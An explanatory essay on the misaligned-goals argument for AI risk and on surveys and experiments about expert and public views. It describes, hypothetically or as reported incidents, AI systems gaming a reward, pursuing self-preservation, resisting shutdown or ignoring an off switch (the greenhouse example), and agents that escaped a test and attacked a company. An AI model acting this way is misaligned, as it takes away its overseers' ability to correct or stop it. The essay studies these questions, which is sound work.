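Someone who fears a robot uprising may be imagining machines that hate people. Specialists who worry about misaligned goals think an AI system could do great harm without hating anyone and might be hard to switch off. Their argument begins with how AI systems come to have goals.

Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding behaviour they like, rather than by writing its goals directly. Training adjusts the system until it produces more of that behaviour, but different goals can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a phone company trains an AI to handle complaints and rewards it whenever a customer closes one. The AI may end up with the goal of solving customers' problems or of getting complaints closed. As long as the complaints are easy, nobody can tell which. When a difficult one arrives, an AI with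 the second goal might keep the customer on hold until he gives up and closes the complaint.

The next step is instrumental convergence, which *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) defines as the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main objectives. The phone company's AI can't close complaints while it is off, and it can close more of them with more computers. The same is largely true of an AI that wants to cure cancer. Nearly any goal therefore gives a capable system some reason to stay on and gather resources, even if it has no fear of death and nobody ever rewarded it for surviving. Some specialists already treat these subgoals as things to monitor. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) describes a proposal from this year for seven warning signs, including self-preservation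 and the unauthorised acquisition of resources.

If both steps are right, developers have to make an AI obedient and can't assume it will be. Even if the phone company's AI had followed instructions for years, that would be weak evidence of what it would do if the company tried to replace it.

Each step is open to doubt. The first step assumes that AI systems have fairly stable goals, but one expert who answered Field's survey wrote that current large language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". The second step shows only that staying on would be useful to the system, which would still have to work this out and be able to act on it. The kind of goal also matters, because an AI whose goal concerns only today's complaints has little reason to resist a shutdown planned for tomorrow. The argument is therefore strongest for very capable systems with long-term goals, and it can't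 show how common such systems will be.

### The off switch

Switching off a misbehaving machine is an obvious answer, but whether the machine would allow it depends on its goals and how certain it is, as a small example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose an AI runs a greenhouse and is considering a new watering schedule. There is a 0.8 probability that the schedule suits the owner's plants, which is worth +10 to her, and a 0.2 probability that it kills her orchids, which is worth −20. The AI cares only about what is good for the owner, but it doesn't know which of these will happen. It can go ahead, switch itself off (worth 0), or tell her the plan and let her switch it off if she objects. If she always judges correctly, the values are:

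going ahead = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

letting her decide = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Deferring is worth twice as much as going ahead, because she stops the plan only when it would do harm, so this AI has a good reason to leave its off switch alone.

Real owners make mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, she sometimes blocks a good plan and sometimes allows a bad one:

letting her decide = 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.2 × (−20) × *e* = 8 − 12*e*

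Deferring is better than going ahead if *e* is below one third, but not otherwise. If she is wrong half the time, deferring is worth 2, and the AI would serve her better by ignoring her.

Whether the AI should defer also depends on how confident it is. If it were 99% sure that the schedule suited the plants, it should defer only to an owner who is wrong less than about 2% of the time. If it were certain, it would gain nothing by deferring even to an owner who is never wrong, since both choices would be worth 10, and it would expect to lose by deferring to anyone else. But an AI that is certain can still be wrong, and the orchids would then die.

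So far the AI's goal has been to do what is good for the owner. Suppose instead that its only goal is to save water, and that the new schedule is worth +10 to it whether or not the orchids survive. Going ahead is then worth 10, while letting a faultless owner decide is worth only 8, because she would block the plan a fifth of the time. This AI therefore does better by not deferring to her, and her good judgement no longer gives it a reason to defer, as it did for the first AI.

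The example is a simple version of a problem from *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) cites that paper as research on machines that at least obey a command to shut down, then considers obedience to orders in general.

In their model, a human repeatedly gives orders to a robot that wants to serve her but doesn't know exactly what she prefers. She knows what she prefers, but some of her orders serve it badly. The robot learns about her preferences from her orders, and each time it can either follow the order or do something else. The researchers measure what she gains from giving it that choice:

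autonomy advantage = expected value of the robot's choice − expected value of following the order

Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot never does worse for a human than a robot that always obeys her, and that it always obeys only if she never makes a mistake. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain for her by disobeying. But it also takes longer to learn what she wants, because her orders are a less reliable guide.

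These proofs assume that the robot's model includes the kinds of things people care about. A self-driving car's model might include speed and cost but not scenery. If its owner tells it to take the slow, expensive coast road, no preference in the model explains the order, so the car treats it as a mistake and takes the motorway. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model leaves out something people care about is less obedient than it should be, while one whose model includes irrelevant things is more obedient. In the long run, they want robots to decide intelligently when to obey, but to err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

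Public intuitions about how a well-meaning robot should behave seem largely consistent with this theory. Most Americans in the AIMS survey thought AI should be subservient, yet participants in the crate experiment trusted robots that refused a dangerous order. But the theory assumes that the robot shares the human's interests, and specialists who worry about misaligned goals doubt that developers can ensure this.

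### Tools and agents among the experts

Experts disagree with each other about this too. Field mentions that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, considers it effectively zero. To find out what lies behind such differences, Field surveyed 111 people who had studied machine learning at graduate level or worked in the field for at least a year. About two thirds were academics. These are some of the results, with average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

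| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
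| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two. Field calls this cluster of beliefs the "AI as a controllable tool" perspective. The last two statements belong to the opposing perspective, "AI as an uncontrollable agent". The survey defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. People with the tool perspective tended to want it sooner.

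The clusters are groups of beliefs, and they don't divide the experts neatly into two camps. At least 20% of respondents must have agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. This is a reasonable position, since someone can think a risk is exaggerated and still want people to work on it.

Academics and safety researchers were only about a third of a point apart on whether AI would develop a drive for self-preservation, but more than a point and a half apart on whether people could always turn AI off. This suggests that many academics accept that an advanced AI might try to stay on, but doubt that it would succeed. If so, they would be more persuaded by evidence that AI systems can get around their controls than by another explanation of why a system might want to.

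The survey is too small to settle this. It probably included only seven safety researchers, since every average for that group is a multiple of one-seventh, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship programme in which Field did the research. Even if Field had drawn the whole sample at random, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people he emailed replied, and he points out that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. If so, the tool view is probably more common among AI researchers than these figures suggest.

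Even so, 37% is not far from the 42% of Americans in the Wisconsin survey who agreed that generative AI can only do what humans tell it to do. The questions differ in an important way, because Field asked about future AI and the Wisconsin researchers asked about existing systems. But members of the public who see AI as a tool clearly share that view with many of the people who build it.

### Does knowing the argument change minds?

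Field suggests that some experts may be sceptical more because they don't know the research on AI safety than because they disagree with it. He asked experts how familiar they were with several terms, including instrumental convergence. In the detailed results, 21% knew it well or fairly well and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, and the true figure is probably higher because the 63% includes some who had heard of the term. The figure in the paper's abstract, that only 21% had heard of it, is therefore wrong.

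Experts who knew the terms were less likely to hold the tool view:

| Term | Belief | Agreement among those familiar with the term | Agreement among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight (methods for controlling and evaluating AI that is more capable than people) | We can always turn AI off | 15% | 41% |
| Instrumental convergence | Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 29% | 41% |

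The first gap is probably too large to be chance, but the second could easily be, since only about 23 people were familiar with instrumental convergence. Familiarity with that term had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

The link may also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Someone can also know an idea without knowing its name. At least 14% of respondents must have expected drives for self-preservation to emerge in advanced AI despite having at most heard of instrumental convergence.

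Field also tested whether reading about the subject would change experts' views. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts:

- an explanation of fears about alignment by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher and textbook author
- an essay by Bill Joy about dangers from technology, mostly technologies other than AI
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner
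- a WIRED article about the malicious use of AI, which served as the comparison because it did not mention existential risk

Respondents rated the same statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were not statistically significant. Only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so the survey could have missed a modest effect. The texts also took less than five minutes to read, which is little time to change the views of someone who has worked on machine learning for years.

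The respondents' complaints suggest that more explanation would not have satisfied everyone. One wrote that the text had "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to extrapolating from a graph and said that anyone who could predict the future from trends would be very rich. Both had understood what they read but wanted a different kind of evidence.

Field borrows a distinction from the researcher Jacob Steinhardt that helps explain this. An engineering approach starts with existing systems and focuses on problems that are already serious or visibly getting worse. A philosophical approach considers what very advanced systems would be like, and allows thought experiments that no current system could carry out. The greenhouse example is philosophical in this sense, and an engineer might reasonably object that she has never seen a watering system resist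 being switched off.

### What worries AI researchers most

A much larger survey by University College London (UCL) seems at first to show that few researchers worry about losing control of AI. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that the UCL team asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam and her colleagues sorted 3,718 answers by hand, and some answers went into more than one category:

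| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI, such as superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

Existential risk was not among the ten most common worries, which Karanam describes as a corrective to media hype. Researchers do have a wide range of concerns, and they seldom mention extinction first. Existential risk, alignment and control together account for 7.4% at most. Some respondents also explicitly dismissed the idea. One, who was worried about powerful people using "stupid" AI for their own benefit, wrote that rogue AI was not a concern.

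But researchers were asked only for their greatest worry. A researcher might think AI has a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe within 30 years and still write "misinformation" because she had just seen some fake videos. The UCL result is therefore compatible with a survey of thousands of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which, according to Field, roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%.

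When Pew asked American adults an open question, about one in ten mentioned loss of control. The questions and categories differ too much to say that this is clearly different from the researchers' 7.4%. Some people in Pew's category meant something other than misaligned goals. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours about one respondent who feared that society would be too slow to regulate and control AI.

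She also said that a notable share of respondents mentioned the films *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. *2001* is closer to the specialists' argument. Its computer kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it, because disconnecting it would put its mission at risk. People who remember the film already know a story about instrumental convergence, though probably not by that name.

### The same questions for experts and the public

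A better way to measure the gap is to ask both groups the same questions. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares two Pew surveys from 2024. The 5,410 adults in the public sample came from a panel that Pew recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. The 1,013 experts lived in the United States and had written papers or given talks for AI conferences. Their answers represent only the experts who replied.

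| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |
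| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 55% | 57% |

The experts were far more hopeful, especially about work. This may be partly because, as Yam told 80,000 Hours, people who thought AI would harm them might no longer be in the industry. But the two groups were about equally worried about inaccurate information and bias, which anyone can observe in existing systems. About six in ten adults and 56% of experts also worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

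These questions are about AI's effects in general, so the answers don't show what either group thinks about misaligned goals. An expert can expect AI to be good for the country and still see a small chance of disaster.

A German study comes closer to the question. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,100 German adults and 119 academic AI experts to rate statements about AI in 10 years' time. Participants rated how likely each development was and whether it would be good or bad. The researchers converted the average ratings to a scale from −100 (will not happen, or negative) to +100 (will happen, or positive):

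| In 10 years, AI ... | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Value: experts | Value: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 | −51 | −46 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | −81 | −43 |
| considers humans as a threat | −47 | −12 | −78 | −43 |
| has its own consciousness | −52 | −11 | −23 | −37 |
| is always subordinate to us in working life | −15 | −5 | +15 | +7 |

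The public thought AI was more likely than not to escape human control, while the experts leaned toward thinking it would not. Both groups thought losing control would be about equally bad, so they differed much more in what they expected than in what they wanted. Neither group was confident that AI would always be subordinate at work, although both thought its subordination would be good on balance.

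Each participant rated only 15 of the 71 statements, so about 25 experts judged each one. By a rough calculation, a gap of less than about 28 points in likelihood could be due to chance. The 42-point gap on human control is well above this, but the gap on subordination is not. The experts were also a convenience sample. Brauner and colleagues contacted people in their own academic networks and researchers who had recently published papers, and 77 of the 119 experts were from Germany.

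The public gave the destruction of humanity a surprisingly mild rating of −43, and some people may have answered carelessly or found the idea too absurd to rate seriously. Careless answers pull an average towards zero, which could explain part of the gap between the public's and the experts' likelihood ratings for extinction. They can't explain why the public's average for loss of control was on the other side of zero from the experts'. A general habit of saying that things will happen is not a good explanation either, because the public gave lower likelihood ratings than the experts across all 71 statements.

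### Experts who are in the news

Most people hear about AI from the few researchers who appear in the media. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the hopes and fears of 330 Americans on Prolific with those of the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the most influential people in AI, as expressed in interviews with the magazine. The list includes researchers, executives, artists and political advisers.

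One paper's summary states that the public fears AI getting out of control, while influencers emphasise regulation. The detailed results support this contrast less clearly. When members of the public described their own hopes and fears, job losses were the most common theme, with 144 mentions, and loss of control was not among the top five. Job losses were also the most common theme among the influencers, with 13 mentions.

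Participants then saw random pairs from a list of 40 hopes and fears and chose which one they would rather spend money on. "Avoid letting AI operate without human oversight" came third, and "Prevent AI from destroying humanity" came sixth. Avoiding strict regulation that would slow AI down came last. But all 40 items came from the influencers' interviews. The high rank of human oversight therefore points more to agreement than to a gap, since the public shared a fear that at least one influencer had already expressed.

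Moreira and colleagues also found that the views of academics and younger influencers were closer to the public's than those of billionaires and older influencers. This is plausible, but the public and the influencers answered different questions. *Time*'s journalists asked each influencer about their own work, so an entrepreneur who talked about products may still worry about losing control of AI. The summary also suggests that influencers talk about regulation "seemingly to deflect attention" from making money, but interviews sorted by theme can't show whether that is their motive.

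### Where the gap lies

The public and the experts want much the same things. In the German study, the two groups' ratings of how good or bad each development would be correlated at 0.86, compared with 0.73 for their ratings of how likely it was. Americans in both groups want more control over AI and fear that regulation will be too weak. The groups disagree about misaligned goals, but not because experts would be happy to see AI escape human control.

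Part of the apparent gap is over what counts as losing control. Most of the work that Chin and colleagues review is about losing control of AI systems themselves. They propose a broader definition, in which people are in control if they can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people could lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, a town might let an AI run its water supply for so long that nobody remembers how to do it by hand. If the AI broke down, the town would have no water, even though the AI had no plans of its own.

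By that definition, some of the public's most common fears are also fears of losing control. A schoolteacher in the Pew survey wrote that AI was slowly taking over children's curiosity and problem-solving skills. This worry is relevant to misaligned goals, though a specialist might say it isn't, because a society that can't think for itself would struggle to notice or correct an AI with the wrong goals.

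Trust explains another part of the gap, though experts also differ in how much they trust companies. McClain and colleagues report that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. In the same surveys, 62% of the public and 53% of all experts had little confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. A person who trusts neither companies nor the government can fear losing control of AI without having a theory of how machines acquire goals.

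The public also gives risks more weight, relative to benefits, than experts do. In the German study, perceived benefits influenced how favourably experts saw AI about three times as much as perceived risks did, compared with about twice as much for the public. Brauner and colleagues suggest that familiarity with AI may make its risks seem smaller to experts. This could be because experts know which fears are unrealistic, or because they have got used to working with AI.

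The widest gap on misaligned goals is probably among the experts. In Field's survey, safety researchers almost unanimously rejected the idea that people can always turn AI off, while academics' answers were spread around the middle. The public seems to be more worried about loss of control than the typical AI researcher but less familiar with the argument than the typical safety researcher. This comparison is indirect because the studies used different questions. Field's statements are in plain language, so a pollster could easily put them to the public.

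All these surveys of experts also predate the incidents of 2026. That summer, OpenAI's agents escaped their test, which provided some of the evidence from real systems that engineers had asked for. It may have changed the engineers' minds about the off switch, or they may have concluded that the company needed better containment.

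## Do risk warnings change what people believe?

The AI experts in Field's survey hardly changed their minds after a few minutes of reading about AI safety. Most of the public has thought about the subject much less, so a warning might change their views more. It could make catastrophe seem more likely, or persuade them to give the danger more priority. It could also change how much they worry about harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

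These effects can occur separately. A woman who reads that AI could wipe out humanity might raise her estimate of the chance from 2% to 10% and still care more about her son's school closing. She might also stop worrying about the software that screens her job applications, because it seems trivial by comparison.

### The distraction hypothesis

The distraction hypothesis is the worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. In 2023, the journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial called for serious discussion of "actual risks" instead, as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on risk assessment.

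Critics disagree about who is being distracted by apocalyptic fears. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that society as a whole is distracted and neglects discussion, research and regulation of problems such as discrimination and privacy. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords was more concerned about policymakers. It considered the fears exaggerated and said they must not distract from more immediate problems, such as cyber attacks and disinformation.

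*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers whether talk of existential risk makes politicians focus on the future, and whether that would distract them from present harms. It concludes that the evidence largely fails to support the distraction hypothesis, because attention to present harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown. But that attention might have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. An experiment can address this by comparing people who read about extinction with similar people who don't.

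### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three such experiments with a total of 10,800 people. They recruited participants on Prolific, balanced the samples for gender and ideology, and let nobody take part twice.

| Study | Date | Participants | What they rated |
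|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2024 | 3,000 Americans | Capability |
| 2 | May 2024 | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Likelihood and impact |
| 3 | June 2024 | 4,800 Americans | Capability, likelihood and impact |

Each study had four groups. Three of them each read five headlines with the short texts that introduce a news article. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks and the third about AI's benefits. The fourth, a control group, read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

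For capability, participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem. For likelihood, they rated the chance that the problem would happen within ten years, and for impact, how significant it would be if it did. The researchers added the likelihood and impact questions after Study 1 because they realised that people might be mixing up the two when they rated capability.

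The table shows how the group that read about existential risks differed from the control group. An adjusted P value below 0.05 conventionally counts as statistically significant. The adjustment is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, some results would look significant by chance.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P value |
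|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
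| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The warnings raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, as if one reader in four had moved up a point and the rest had not changed. The article gives no comparable figure for how likely people thought a catastrophe was within ten years. Someone can believe that AI could destroy humanity without expecting it to, so the experiments are weaker evidence that warnings change people's forecasts.

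Six of the seven ratings for immediate harms rose, although only one rise was significant after adjustment. If the warnings had distracted people from those harms, most of the ratings should have fallen. The only one that fell was the impact rating in Study 2, and its drop of 0.42 points narrowly missed significance. When Hoes and Gilardi asked the question again in Study 3, the rating rose slightly.

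Judging by the published P values, the two impact results differ by more than chance would easily explain. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated only one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while the Americans in Study 3 rated all of them. Either difference could have contributed to the gap. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points, plus or minus roughly 0.2, so warnings may make present harms seem very slightly less important.

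In Study 3, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Yet they rated the impact of the two about equally, which seems odd because the end of humanity would matter far more than biased software. As in the German study by Brauner and colleagues, many people may not have taken the extinction ratings seriously.

### Does this refute the distraction hypothesis?

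The experiments are fairly good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people much less worried about present harms. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that any fall in the ratings of likelihood and impact in Study 3 was at most about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

The warnings may have made AI look worse in general. In Hoes and Gilardi's Study 1, perceptions of AI's capability to cause immediate harm rose significantly. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, readers of the warning articles became less positive about AI's effect on society. But the control group in Hoes and Gilardi's studies read nothing, so part of the rise they found could come from reading any bad news about AI.

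Distraction also partly involves time and money, which ratings don't measure. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could give high ratings to all of them. A senator could be as worried as ever about biased hiring software and still devote her committee's only hearing of the month to extinction. Rankings come closer to testing this because one risk can rise only if another falls. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings in the first two studies and asked about the importance of other problems in society, but their article focuses on the ratings.

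Another objection is that the control group had already lived through 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. If the news had already distracted people from immediate harms, five more headlines might not have made much difference. But then we would expect people to be preoccupied with extinction, and they still rated immediate harms as more likely.

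Hoes and Gilardi tested individuals, but much of the criticism is about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, treats their result as evidence against a simple, individual-level version of the hypothesis. That leaves open what happens to political agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. The overview also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

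In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. To learn whether institutions make that trade-off, a researcher would have to look at their budgets and calendars, for example by checking whether funders that began to support work on existential risk gave less to work on discrimination than similar funders that didn't.

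### An evening at Harvard

A book talk gives a speaker much longer to make the case than five headlines, which take a minute or two to read. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of a survey given before and after one such talk, at Harvard University on March 11, 2026. Kestin and Soares were measuring the effect of their own event. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote, and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, moderated.

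Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. One was that language models may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have, because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

For the main question, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the researchers calculated averages from the midpoints.

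| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Chose a range of 40% or higher | 57% | 65% |
| Average confidence in their estimate (1 to 5) | 2.72 | 3.02 |
| Very or completely confident | 17% | 28% |
| Agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

The paper's abstract highlights a rise in the median from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was. The median moved up one answer range, and the midpoints of the two ranges are 20 points apart. The average rose by only about six points. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and six chose a lower one.

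Almost everyone already agreed that AI risk should be a global priority, so this measure had little room to rise. The clearest change was that about 11 more people agreed strongly. But the statement is easy to agree with, since it places AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, and agreeing doesn't require giving anything up. In the poll Jain reported, few of the voters who thought extinction likely put AI among their top issues. Asking the Harvard audience how they would divide a fixed budget between AI, pandemics and nuclear war would be a better test of priority.

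People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more:

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Confidence also rose most among those who had heard only a little, by 0.8 points on the five-point scale. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments. This is possible, but only two experts lowered their estimates, and that could easily be chance.

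All four groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers were not simply catching up. However, people reported only after the event how much they had heard beforehand. Those who had just learned a lot might have underestimated what they knew before, which would make newcomers seem easier to persuade than they were.

### No control group

An hour is too short for much else to have happened, so something about the evening almost certainly caused the rise, though it may not have been the arguments. People answered the same questions before and after listening to a man who plainly thought the right answer was high, and some may have raised their estimates out of politeness. The survey's anonymity reduces that pressure, but Kestin and Soares acknowledge that it can't remove it entirely.

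Another 40 people answered only the first survey. They may have left early because they were unconvinced, or for unrelated reasons. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who took the first survey would still be about 4.4 points, so their absence could explain only part of the effect.

The audience was also far from typical. Before the talk, 93% agreed that AI risk should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares compare this with 70% of American voters in a 2023 YouGov poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who choose to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are presumably more open to its argument than people who don't.

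The study therefore shows that an hour of talk and discussion can make interested, already worried people more worried, at least by the end of the event. It doesn't reliably estimate the effect on anyone else. The general public's views might shift more, since most people know less than this audience did, or people might find the warnings ridiculous. If a future event has more applicants than seats, the organisers could allocate the seats by lottery and also survey the applicants who miss out, who would form a control group of equally interested people.

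### Short arguments

A less formal study of a more ordinary audience found a much smaller change. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Grace and Young (2024) describe four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, read one argument, and then gave a second estimate. The argument was either one of ten for AI risk or a control, which was presented as being about a threat from AI but discussed AI's contribution to music production.

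In the main poll, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rose by about 1.3% (presumably percentage points). The control argument raised estimates less than most of the others, but participants found it more compelling than most. Grace and Young consider this evidence against the idea that people can tell a relevant argument from random noise.

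The nearly even split between rises and falls suggests that many people change their answer in no particular direction when asked the same question twice. At the Harvard event, nearly five times as many people went up as down, so careless answering can't explain that rise.

Warnings can also backfire. In the first poll, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates went up on average. The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments, but Soares could answer them, whereas in the poll they came last. The poll alone can't show whether a reply would have changed the result. In real life, people hear arguments from both sides in no fixed order, so an experiment that presents only the warning probably overstates the warning's effect.

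The results also depend on how researchers ask about change. In a small pilot by Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for safe AI, 79% of people said they had become more concerned after spending an average of three minutes with educational material about catastrophic risks. By comparison, 20% raised their estimates in Grace and Young's main poll, and 33% did at Harvard. The pilot measured concern rather than probability estimates. It is also easy to tell the person who gave you a text that it made an impression, so asking the same question before and after is a stricter test.

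### Reports of AI misbehaviour

Real incidents might persuade people who find an argument too speculative. Engagious's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 where people turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The first script relied on warnings from the heads of AI companies. The second replaced them with the story of that summer's attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

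Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives no figures. The second script also differed in other ways, such as acknowledging that AI risk sounds like science fiction and arguing that AI is dehumanizing instead of that it makes people dumber. An experiment could isolate the effect of the incident by adding it to an otherwise identical text.

Frightening pictures seem to be less persuasive than written warnings. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports an earlier survey experiment in which Americans who read about AI as a "Pandora's box" supported it less than those who read about social progress. Pictures of menacing AIs from films made no difference.

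### Comparing the effects

Long essays have also had modest effects. In an experiment reported in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), the blogger Scott Alexander asked about 3,000 of his readers to read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four were about AI risk, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether people live in a computer simulation. Average concern about AI risk rose by 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, and readers of the AI essays ended up significantly more concerned than readers of the placebo.

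Alexander also asked about separate steps in the argument. Readers became slightly more likely to think that a superintelligent AI would turn hostile (from 6.4 to 6.8 out of 10) and that it would defeat humanity if it did (from 6.8 to 7.1). They were already quite sure that a human-level AI would become superintelligent within 30 years, and the essays did not change that.

Newcomers were not clearly easier to persuade, unlike at Harvard. Concern rose by 0.8 points among readers who knew only a little about the subject, but the difference from the overall average could have been due to chance. Only about 2% of readers had never heard of the debate, so the experiment shows little about people who are completely new to it.

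To compare studies with different scales, the table expresses each rise as a share of the distance from the lowest possible answer to the highest:

| Study | What people read or heard | Outcome | Rise | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, Study 1 | Five headlines | Capability for existential harm (1 to 5) | 0.28 | 7% |
| Hoes and Gilardi, Study 3 | Five headlines | Capability for existential harm (1 to 5) | 0.25 | 6% |
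| Hoes and Gilardi, Study 3 | Five headlines | Capability for existential harm (1 to 10) | 0.31 | 3% |
| Slate Star Codex | A long essay | Concern about AI risk (1 to 10) | 0.5 | 6% |
| Kestin and Soares | A one-hour event | Probability of catastrophe | 6.4 points | 6% |
| Grace and Young | One short argument | Probability of catastrophe | About 1.3 points | 1% |

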